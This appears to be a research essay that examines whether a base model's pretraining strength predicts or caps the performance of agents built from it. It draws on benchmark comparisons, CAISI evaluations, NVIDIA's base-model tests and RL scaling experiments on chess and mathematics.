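On SWE-Lancer Diamond, which also consists of software jobs, the result was the opposite, and GPT-4.5 solved three times as many jobs as o3-mini. It's not clear why, but the jobs in SWE-Lancer may depend more on broad knowledge, or the two benchmarks' harnesses may have suited different models. The claim that o3-mini was the better agent therefore depends on the choice of benchmark.

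Sources also disagree about which system scored 61%. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* attributes the score to deep research, OpenAI's web-search agent built on its larger reasoning model o3. But Neowin puts deep research 30 points above GPT-4.5, at about 68%, which suggests that Helicone is right to attribute the 61% to o3-mini. Either way, a reasoning model beat GPT-4.5 by at least 23 points.

The scores and OpenAI's statement about GPT-4.5's size are public, but very little about the models' training is. The claim that o3-mini has a smaller base is an inference from its name and its poor recall of facts. OpenAI has not disclosed how much agentic training either model received, so the claim that GPT-4.5 received less is also an inference, based mostly on the fact that it is not a reasoning model.

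GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, does not reason at length before answering, and neither does GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, about 17 points more than GPT-4.5 and 21 more than GPT-4o. A model can therefore outperform GPT-4.5 on this benchmark without long reasoning. Outside observers disagree about whether GPT-4.1 shares a base model with GPT-4o, so it is unclear how much of its 21-point lead over GPT-4o came from post-training.

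Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI itself judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), almost twice GPT-4.5's score. GPT-5 probably also took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5.

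Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how new methods for training reasoning models made the reduction possible. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of post-training matches what had previously taken $200 million plus $2 million.

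OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and presumably got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments, all of which are harder to find for a larger model, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. On this account, OpenAI found a way to improve in the short run that took fewer resources, rather than concluding that a strong base was useless.

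The comparison is evidence against the idea that a regulator could rank agents by the size of their base models. If Epoch AI's tenfold estimate is about right, a developer with better post-training methods can get an equally good model from a base with a tenth of the pretraining. The ranking effect applies to different bases under the same post-training, so the comparison doesn't count against it.

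Epoch AI also expected the advantage to be temporary. Tripling post-training compute adds only about 2% to the total when post-training makes up 1% of it, but doubles the total when post-training makes up half. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning grows tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. After that, improving a model by scaling up either stage would require much more total compute, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

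It is uncertain whether GPT-5 needed GPT-4.5's base model. Epoch AI notes that a larger model could write training data for a smaller one, which would then benefit from pretraining that does not appear in its own compute budget. In AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, forecasters considered several ways for OpenAI to build a later model, including training GPT-4.5 further and distilling it into a smaller model. They slightly favoured further training, but they were guessing from outside the company. If OpenAI did distil GPT-4.5 into GPT-5, the larger base model contributed to the better agent.

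### Level on science questions, apart as agents

CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models include several pairs of models that score about the same on knowledge tests but perform differently as agents. The newest report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a company network, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The report gives no knowledge scores, so the gap could simply reflect a weaker model overall. A later evaluation is unlikely to settle this soon because CAISI, now under a new name, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

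CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published earlier that July, is more informative. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The table pairs it with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The other pair comes from CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
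| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 79.5% | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 87.1% | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (private; software) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive (cybersecurity) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private; puzzles) | – | – | 46% | 63% |

In both pairs, the two models score about the same on GPQA, but the American model leads by 16 to 19 points on PortBench, where an agent has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. These results suggest that the Chinese models match their rivals in knowledge but lack agentic training, though there are three reasons to be cautious about that interpretation.

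Science tests don't distinguish strong models well when scores are near the maximum. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than GLM-5.2, scored only 1.5 points higher on GPQA, at 92.9%, but it scored 80.1% on PortBench. Models with equal GPQA scores may differ considerably in what they learned from pretraining. Post-training can also raise GPQA scores, as it did by 9 points for R1-0528 on an unchanged base, so GPQA is a poor measure of the base model.

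Alternatively, the gap may depend on whether the test was public. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not released it, so no developer can have trained on its tasks or on close imitations of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trails Opus 4.6 by 17 points on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles with no agentic work. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a smaller gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is public. GLM-5.2 was only about 4 points behind Opus 4.8 when the testing company vals.ai ran both in the same harness. Chinese developers may have trained their models for the best-known benchmarks, including agentic ones, and left them weaker on unfamiliar tasks of every kind.

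Public software tests could also overstate the ability of the American models. OpenAI's audit implies that roughly 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are defective, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the defective ones would score about 84%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Having memorized some solutions would explain the higher score, but CAISI describes its score as the share of test cases passed, which can be higher than the share of tasks solved.

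The remaining possible explanation is the harness, since agents often do worse in software they did not train with. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in a generic harness and says that its own SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. But the American models also score lower in CAISI's tests. GPT-5 leads Kimi K2 Thinking by 3.6 points in DeepSeek's table and by 6.8 in CAISI's, so the change in conditions widens that lead by only about 3 points. An effect of that size would not explain a gap of 16 or 19 points.

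CAISI's December 2025 results include a pair of models that avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored below DeepSeek's R1 on all three tests of knowledge and science, by 2 points on MMLU-Pro, 5 on MMMLU and 1.4 on GPQA. But it scored far higher on agent tasks, with 42.6% against 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 49.5% against 16.7% on Cybench. OpenAI released gpt-oss seven months after R1, when training models to use tools had become routine, and this later post-training is the most likely explanation for such a large lead.

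OpenAI also trained gpt-oss further to test how capable it could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the resulting model still fell short of o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. This is consistent with a practical limit on what OpenAI could achieve with the effort it made, but one team's attempt on one model can't establish a hard limit.

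### One general factor and a smaller one

Individual pairs are easy to pick selectively, so it helps to look at many models and benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum accounts for about half of the variation. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, and the weights for GPQA (0.30) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23) are similar. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

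A second, much weaker component separates agentic work from the rest. Tests of office work, computer use and a factory-building game have the largest positive weights, while tests of vision and very hard mathematics have negative weights. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 is at the low end. The component is barely stronger than random data would produce, but Epoch AI still takes it seriously because it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding. This suggests that a developer can push agentic skill somewhat above or below a model's general level.

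Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both explanations predict much the same scores. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialised RL tasks as better evidence.

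If performance on every task depends on one underlying ability, and pretraining supplies most of it, a weak base model would hold an agent back on all of them. If each ability instead depends on separate training, a developer with enough training tasks could build a good software agent on a mediocre base model, but would have to start again for the next skill. Epoch AI's data can't distinguish between these cases because it covers only finished models, whose pretraining and post-training usually improved together.

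The size of the general factor is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the models' profiles look more alike than they are. A simpler measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period give higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

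The seven models in CAISI's December 2025 table span less time, and their order depends heavily on the choice of tests. The rank correlation between MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Verified is about 0.95, so these two tests order the models almost identically. Between GPQA and SWE-bench Verified it is 0.57, mainly because Opus 4 is fifth of seven on GPQA's science questions but first at repairing software. Between MMLU-Pro and Cybench it is only about 0.35, because gpt-oss is last on MMLU-Pro but second on Cybench.

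MMLU-Pro is probably the best of these tests for judging a finished model's base, since extra post-training hardly changed the score between R1 and R1-0528. But the 0.95 reflects only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them. R1 and V3.1 are 1.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro and 29 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 and V3.1, which come from different companies and have different base models, are 0.8 points apart on MMLU-Pro and 8 points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

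## Can an agent's performance be predicted from its base model?

An agent's performance can be predicted, at least roughly, from its base model. Researchers at NVIDIA tested ten open base models and compared the results with the scores of the agents that developers had built from them. Their best test ranked the base models in nearly the same order as the agents. In a smaller experiment, three of the base models also ranked in the predicted order after identical training. This is good evidence that testing base models can predict how their agents will rank, but it doesn't show how much any of the ten could improve with more training.

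A reliable prediction would help developers, who must choose a base model before paying for post-training. Testing the base model directly also measures the results of pretraining alone, whereas a finished model's scores include the effects of later training.

### Predicting agents from ordinary benchmarks

The idea comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Such a formula usually holds for only one family of models, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this problem by using each model's benchmark scores instead of its compute. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis, the method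 Epoch AI later used on finished models. A single weighted sum of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three sums for about 97%.

They then used the three sums to predict success on other tasks:

success rate ≈ σ(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three sums, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The remaining numbers come from fitting the curve to known results. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models' scores on two collections of agent tasks, then predicted the scores of the top 10% of models. The predictions for GPT-4 were close on both.

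However, the benchmark scores in this part of the study came from models that had already learned to follow instructions. The result shows that a finished model's agent scores can be predicted from its other scores, but not that they could have been predicted from the base model.

### Finding the step that solves the task

Running a base model as an agent is a poor way to predict how well it will perform after post-training. When Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified without help, five solved nothing, including the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solves 80.6% after post-training. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six. Base models do better when they are given an easier format and the first three steps are supplied, as in the ASAP method. Yu and colleagues went further and supplied almost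 the whole trajectory.

They began with software tasks that a strong agent, such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, had completed successfully. For each trajectory, they looked for the step that fixed the problem:

1. They listed every step at which the agent changed the code.
2. They replayed the trajectory up to one of those steps in a fresh copy of the project and ran the task's tests.
3. They repeated this for other steps until they had found the earliest one after which the tests passed.

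The decisive step is the first one at which the agent's accumulated code changes pass the tests. It is T* = min{T : V(P_T) = 1}, where P_T is the sum of all code changes up to and including step T, and V equals 1 if the tests pass. To save time, they used binary search, testing a step near the middle and then repeating this in the half that had to contain a change from failing to passing. This can miss the earliest success if an agent fixed the bug, broke the code again and then repaired it.

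The base model then sees everything before the decisive step, including the files the strong agent opened and its earlier edits. By that point, the strong agent has already done most of the searching. Finding the bug is a large part of an agent's work, but a base model can do well from here even if it could never have found the bug itself.

### Three ways to test a base model at that step

One test measures how probable the base model finds the strong agent's winning action. The score is in bits per byte:

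bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier text)

The sum runs over the tokens of the action, and B is the action's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Lower scores are better. On one set of trajectories, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored 0.092 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-Base scored 0.149. For a 1,000-byte action, those scores correspond to 92 and 149 bits, and each extra bit halves the probability the model gives the action. The researchers left out the fixed parts of the tool-call format to reduce the penalty for models that don't know it.

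In another test, which is multiple choice, the base model has to pick the winning action over three alternatives that other models proposed at the same point and that failed the tests. It can write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it picks a letter. Because models tend to favour certain letters, the researchers asked each question four times with the options in rotated positions and averaged the probabilities. On 756 questions, the ten base models scored between 28.7% and 50.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

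In the last test, the base model takes over the task at the decisive step and has up to three steps to finish the repair. Any repair that passes the task's own tests counts as a success. The score is pass@k, with k up to 32. The harness prompts the model for an edit, with a note that the investigation is complete, and writes the opening characters of the tool call for it. In a trial on eight tasks, supplying those characters raised the share of usable replies from 27% to 50%. Even with this help, the test partly measures whether a base model can write a tool call.

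The sampling test shows that a score of zero can greatly understate what a base model can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model, which solved no tasks from the start, succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 77.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in this test. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of original software tasks (not Together AI's agent of the same name), it succeeded on 41.7%. The rate may be lower because the DeepSWE tasks are harder, but the model may also have remembered some of the published fixes for SWE-bench Verified.

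### How closely the rankings agree

To compare two rankings, Yu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. For ten models, the formula simplifies to ρ = 1 − Σd²/165. The likelihood test's best result, 0.964, therefore means that the squared differences add up to 6. Swapping two neighbours adds 2, so an otherwise perfect ranking with three separate pairs of neighbours swapped would give the same result. A random order would give a sum of about 165 and a correlation near zero.

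The table shows the correlation between tests of the ten base models and the scores of their post-trained versions. The three tests at the decisive step use trajectories from DeepSWE.

| Test of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the winning action | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Sampling from the decisive step (32 attempts) | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| Multiple choice among patches | 0.867 | 0.796 |
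| RepoBench (completing code that depends on other files) | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| MBPP (short standalone functions) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| HumanEval (short standalone functions) | −0.394 | −0.571 |

Skill at writing short functions is evidently a poor guide to which base model will make the best software agent. RepoBench, which requires the model to use code from elsewhere in the project, is closer to the agent's job, and its scores predict the ranking of the agents far better than MBPP scores do. Yu and colleagues suggest that scores on tests like MBPP are too close together to separate the models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ten models span 19 points on MBPP and only 10 on RepoBench.

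HumanEval's failure is surprising because Ruan and colleagues had found it to be one of the most important predictors of agent scores. The models they studied covered a much wider range of ability, and HumanEval was still difficult for many of them in 2024. Developers have since had years to train models on similar exercises. A benchmark that predicts agent scores for one generation of models may not predict them for the next.

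Ten models are too few for the exact figures to be reliable. Yu and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.99 for the likelihood test and 0.42 to 0.96 for RepoBench. These intervals are too narrow, because the approximation assumes the ten models are independent, and five of them come from two developers, NVIDIA and DeepSeek.

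The results also depend on the choice of trajectories. With trajectories from another benchmark, SWE-Pro, the likelihood test still reached 0.96, but multiple choice fell to 0.61, well below RepoBench. The researchers compared several versions of their tests on the same ten models, and the version that does best on a small sample usually does a little worse on a new one. Scoring the likelihood of only the decisive step instead of every step raised the result from 0.915 to 0.964, but with ten models that improvement could easily be luck.

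The sampling test with 16 attempts on DeepSWE put eight of the ten models in the right position and swapped the other two, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Their post-trained versions score 2.1 points apart, which is less than the 6.6-point difference between two teams' measurements of one model in the same harness, so the true order of the two models is uncertain. The test reliably separated base models that led to agents scoring 80%, 70% and 55%, which is probably as much as anyone could expect from it.

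It is less clear what the likelihood test measures. When Yu and colleagues had models answer the multiple-choice DeepSWE questions by choosing the most probable patch, the models got only 26% to 28% right. They therefore assigned the failing patches about the same probability as the working one, so the likelihood score can't depend mainly on recognising the correct fix. It more likely reflects how well the model predicts what a competent agent would write at that point, which could come from a good understanding of software or from having seen many agent trajectories in pretraining.

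### The same training for three base models

The post-trained models in the main comparison come from different laboratories with different training methods. To remove that difference, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models on the same examples for 1,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens, and tested them in the same harness.

| Base model | After identical SFT | Developer's own version | Bits per byte | Success within 32 attempts |
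|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Base | 28.5% | 38.8% | 0.149 | 13.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-Base | 53.1% | 60.5% | 0.100 | 34.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 61.2% | 69.2% | 0.092 | 46.9% |

All three tests predicted this order when they used SWE-Pro trajectories. Three items can be ordered in six ways, so each test had a one-in-six chance of being right by luck. With DeepSWE trajectories, the likelihood and multiple-choice tests each reversed one pair. The experiment is therefore a weak check on the predictions.

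The size of the gaps is more informative. The developers' own versions of the weakest and strongest models are 30.4 points apart. If most of that gap came from better post-training at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, identical training should have narrowed it, but the gap after identical training was 32.7 points. Qwen also came first even though NVIDIA supplied the training examples, which would, if anything, have suited its own Nemotron models. For these three models, most of the difference must have existed before post-training.

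### Cheaper tests with flawed questions

Other groups have tried to predict post-training results with questions alone, without running any code. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about online research, drawn from records of people and agents at work. In some questions the base model has to choose the best plan for the next step, and in others it has to write the next command or pick out the faulty code. The researchers often made wrong options by having a language model alter a correct one, for instance by leaving out a step or changing the order.

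APTBench was built because ordinary benchmarks had failed to predict agent scores. Six models whose base versions scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. APTBench scores followed the agent scores much more closely. But such correlations depend heavily on which models are sampled. In CAISI's tests of seven finished models, rankings on the harder MMLU-Pro almost exactly matched those on SWE-bench Verified.

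Yu and colleagues confirmed this on their own ten base models, with a rank correlation of 0.879 for the software questions and 0.903 for the research questions. But when they audited 1,682 of the software questions, they judged 43.2% invalid because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally correct. The exact share is open to dispute, since NVIDIA was promoting a rival method and relied on automated review, but some errors are indisputable, such as a question in which two options had identical wording and only one counted as right.

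In the worst set of questions, about handling errors during installation, 90.5% were invalid, yet scores on it still had a correlation of 0.770 with SWE-bench Verified. A test can apparently rank base models quite well even when most of its answer key is defective, perhaps because stronger models are better at guessing the answer the question writer intended. So a high correlation is poor evidence that a test measures the skill it is named after.

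The other parts of APTBench support this. Locating the faulty code is essential to repairing software, but the questions about it had a correlation of only 0.377 with repair scores. The best predictor was a set of research questions in Chinese, scored by how much the model's answer overlapped with a reference answer. Its correlation was 0.988, higher than that of any of NVIDIA's tests on DeepSWE. With 19 sets of questions and ten models, one set was likely to correlate very strongly by chance. The correlation may also be high because nearly any demanding task reflects a model's general ability.

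Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, applied a similar idea to medical advice, legal and financial questions, complex instructions and creative writing. Their method, RuDE, has the base model choose between two answers of similar length, one that meets every item on a checklist and one that fails one to five of them. Across up to 16 base models, the share of correct choices correlated above 0.90 with the scores of the instruction-tuned versions. The study didn't include agents.

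Some RuDE scores are hard to interpret. Even with the easier pairs, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly in only 41.4% of cases on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Something other than poor judgement must have lowered its score, possibly trouble answering in the required format. If so, RuDE may predict post-training results partly by measuring how well a base model already follows a format.

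### Does "strong" mean large?

Only loosely. Five of the ten base models in NVIDIA's study have well-documented sizes.

| Base model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified, after post-training | Terminal-Bench 2.1, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 71.3% | 34.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 70.7% | 53.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 57.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 69.2% | 48.3% |
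| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 52.0% | 39.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the larger model scores higher in nine of the ten pairs. But the differences in score are only weakly related to the differences in size. Kimi K2 is nearly 30 times as large as the Qwen model and scores 2 points higher, while the Qwen model is about a third larger than Gemma and scores 17 points higher. On Terminal-Bench, size and score are practically unrelated (rank correlation −0.1). Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5-Air, the only two of the five base models from 2025, have the lowest scores there.

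The training experiments support the same conclusion. The Qwen model beat Nemotron 3 Super after the same fine-tuning, although Nemotron 3 Super is probably much larger (its successor has 120 billion weights). Li and colleagues trained three base models with RL to give medical advice. Qwen3-4B then performed better than the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B, as RuDE had predicted.

On APTBench's software questions, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B scored 49.9%, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights. Among models of 3 to 4 billion weights, Qwen3-4B scored 38.8% and SmolLM3-3B 24.3%. Qin, Xi and colleagues conclude that training data, particularly whether it includes data for agents, matters more than size. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores and didn't train any models to test it.

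### Giving every model the same practice first

A more direct way to compare base models, called train-before-test, is to give each one the same short training before testing it. This is meant to keep models that already know the test's format from having an advantage.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) presents a version that needs almost no training data. It first trains the model with RL on a single question with a known answer. It then trains the model on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding each attempt that agrees with the majority of the model's attempts. In mathematics, specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. After all of the models, including the base model, were trained this way, the gap almost disappeared.

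The result supports the view that much of the difference between models with the same base comes from familiarity with the task. Memorising test questions doesn't explain it, because models scored almost as well on questions they had not practised on. But the practice is itself a form of RL, and it greatly raised the base model's score. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of post-training can do as much as some elaborate recipes, not that post-training is unimportant. One model that DeepSeek had distilled from its much stronger R1 kept its lead, so a strong teacher seems to add something beyond practice. The study covered mathematics and medical diagnosis but no software agents.

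Wang and Heckel also found that when they fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on 1,000 examples, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on where the examples came from. NVIDIA used only one set of examples in its controlled experiment. A different set might have reversed the order of Qwen and Nemotron 3 Super, which finished 8 points apart. It is much less likely to have closed the gap to Nemotron 3 Nano, which was another 25 points behind.

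### From a ranking to a cap

These correlations could mean that the base model caps the agent, but differences in post-training could also explain them. A laboratory that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, because it has more money, better engineers and more data for both. The finished agents would then rank in the same order as their base models even if most of the differences between them came from post-training. NVIDIA's controlled experiment is evidence against this explanation for three models, but nobody has repeated it for the other seven.

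Identical post-training also can't correct for the agent trajectories that some developers add in mid-training. A base model trained on them will better predict a strong agent's next action, and it will probably learn to be an agent faster. The tests may therefore partly measure this earlier training. Mid-training took only 2.4% of the compute in Olmo 3's final runs, so a developer might be able to give another base model the same advantage with fairly little compute.

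Even a perfect ranking of agents would not show how high they could score. If better training doubled every agent's odds of success, their order and the rank correlation would stay the same. Agents trained from the Nemotron 3 Nano base model scored 28.5% after NVIDIA's experimental fine-tuning and 38.8% after its full post-training. Part of that difference may come from the harness, but the base model's test results, which are the same in both cases, don't indicate which score is closer to its limit.

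To test for a cap, someone would have to train a low-ranking base model much harder than a higher-ranking one. The closest case is an unplanned comparison between GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. APTBench places GLM-4.5-Air's base model slightly above Qwen3-30B-A3B on software questions and 6 points above it on research questions, and RuDE also ranks it slightly higher. After the intensive SWE-TRACE training, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 57.6% for the version of GLM-4.5-Air that its developer released. The Qwen agent had learned from stronger teachers, and the base models were close to begin with, but more agentic training still reversed the order that tests of the base models had predicted.

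## Does more pretraining raise what reinforcement learning can reach?

In small models, better pretraining leads to better results after RL. Two research groups found this by pretraining models on different amounts or mixtures of data and then giving them the same RL. These experiments avoid the main weakness of comparing finished agents, which is that a laboratory with good pretraining probably has good post-training too. But the models only played chess or solved mathematics problems, without tools.

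### The chess experiment

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose chess because they could control the training data and check every move. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. Pretraining runs ranged from about 200 million to about 52 billion tokens.

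SFT then taught the models to reason in chess moves, instead of words, before making a move. Each example listed several ways the game might continue, followed by the best one. A pretrained model with 200 million weights proposed the continuations for all the examples, so models of every size learned from the same examples.

The RL puzzles each had only one correct line of play. The model made a move, the software replied with the opponent's move, and this continued until the model finished the puzzle or made a mistake. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The model made eight attempts at each puzzle.

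RL is expensive, so the researchers limited their main set of RL runs to four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights). For each of these, they started from several points in pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For each combination, they fitted a line to the success rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

success rate = R_ref + B × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

C is the amount of compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. R_ref is the success rate at C_ref, and B is the gain in success rate from each tenfold increase in C. If R_ref were 30% and B were 5 percentage points, the model would score 25% with a tenth of the reference compute and 20% with a hundredth.

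The researchers could then check whether pretraining predicts R_ref and B. They measured pretraining quality by the loss on games that were not in the model's training data, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the moves people played.

Loss almost perfectly predicted R_ref, the success rate after the reference amount of RL, with a rank correlation of −0.99. On the fitted curve, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises this success rate from about 14% to 24%. A similar curve explained 70% of the variation between models before RL, compared with 98% afterwards. RL therefore did not even out the differences left by pretraining.

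The 98% fit partly depends on extrapolation. By the paper's compute formula, even 5,000 RL updates to the 20-million-weight model take less than 10¹⁹ operations, so the researchers had to extend that model's line at least tenfold to reach the reference amount. However, the fit was almost as good (97%) with a reference amount of 10¹⁸, which that model's training could reach.

More pretraining also modestly increased the gain from additional RL compute. When the researchers refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and ten times more weights added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

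The law also predicted runs that the researchers had left out of the fit. It used only a model's size and number of pretraining tokens, and its typical error along the RL curve was about 2 points. The error was about the same for a few extra RL runs at two sizes not used in the fit (32 and 410 million weights), but it rose to almost 5 points when the researchers left out every run of the largest model and predicted those from the smaller ones. That is still fairly accurate, but it is a poor sign for extending the law to models hundreds of times larger.

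Shen and colleagues also report that during SFT they did not turn on a setting that helps models handle longer text, which hurt the smaller models most. This makes comparisons between model sizes less reliable, but it should mostly not affect comparisons within one size, which matter more here.

### How to divide a budget

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between pretraining for longer and leaving more for RL. For the 20-million-weight model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, the model is so weak that extra RL can't make up for the lost pretraining. With a larger budget, each further token of pretraining helps less, and extra RL becomes the better use of the budget.

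The fitted law also implies that RL's best share of compute rises with model size, from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-weight model is the best choice to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-weight model is. The exact share matters little, because the predicted success rate is nearly the same for a range of shares around the best one.

These shares apply to pass@1. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining often raised it more than RL did. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that RL cannot take a model beyond what its base model can already do. These results fit that view, though other researchers dispute it.

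To test whether the pattern extends to language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical text. They saved 14 versions, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, and gave each one the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems. Again, versions with lower loss scored higher after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the direction of the chess results, but a single pretraining run at one model size gives little evidence of how large the effect is in language models.

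### Why early progress doesn't show the limit

A straight line has no highest point, so the chess law can't tell us where RL stops helping. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve that does level off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as RL compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises (it is not the B in the chess law). The curve describes one model trained with one method on one set of problems.

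Two models with very different ceilings can look the same early in training. Suppose both start at 10% and have B = 1, but one has A = 50% and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has A = 90% and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 13.6% | 13.8% |
| 200 | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 46.4% | 76.7% |
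| 100,000 | 49.6% | 88.4% |

After 200 GPU-hours, the two models are 0.6 points apart, which could easily be noise on a test of 1,000 problems. Scores at that point don't reliably show which model will end up near 50% and which near 90%. The early curves look alike because the model with the higher ceiling has twice as much to gain but needs twice as much compute to make half of its gain.

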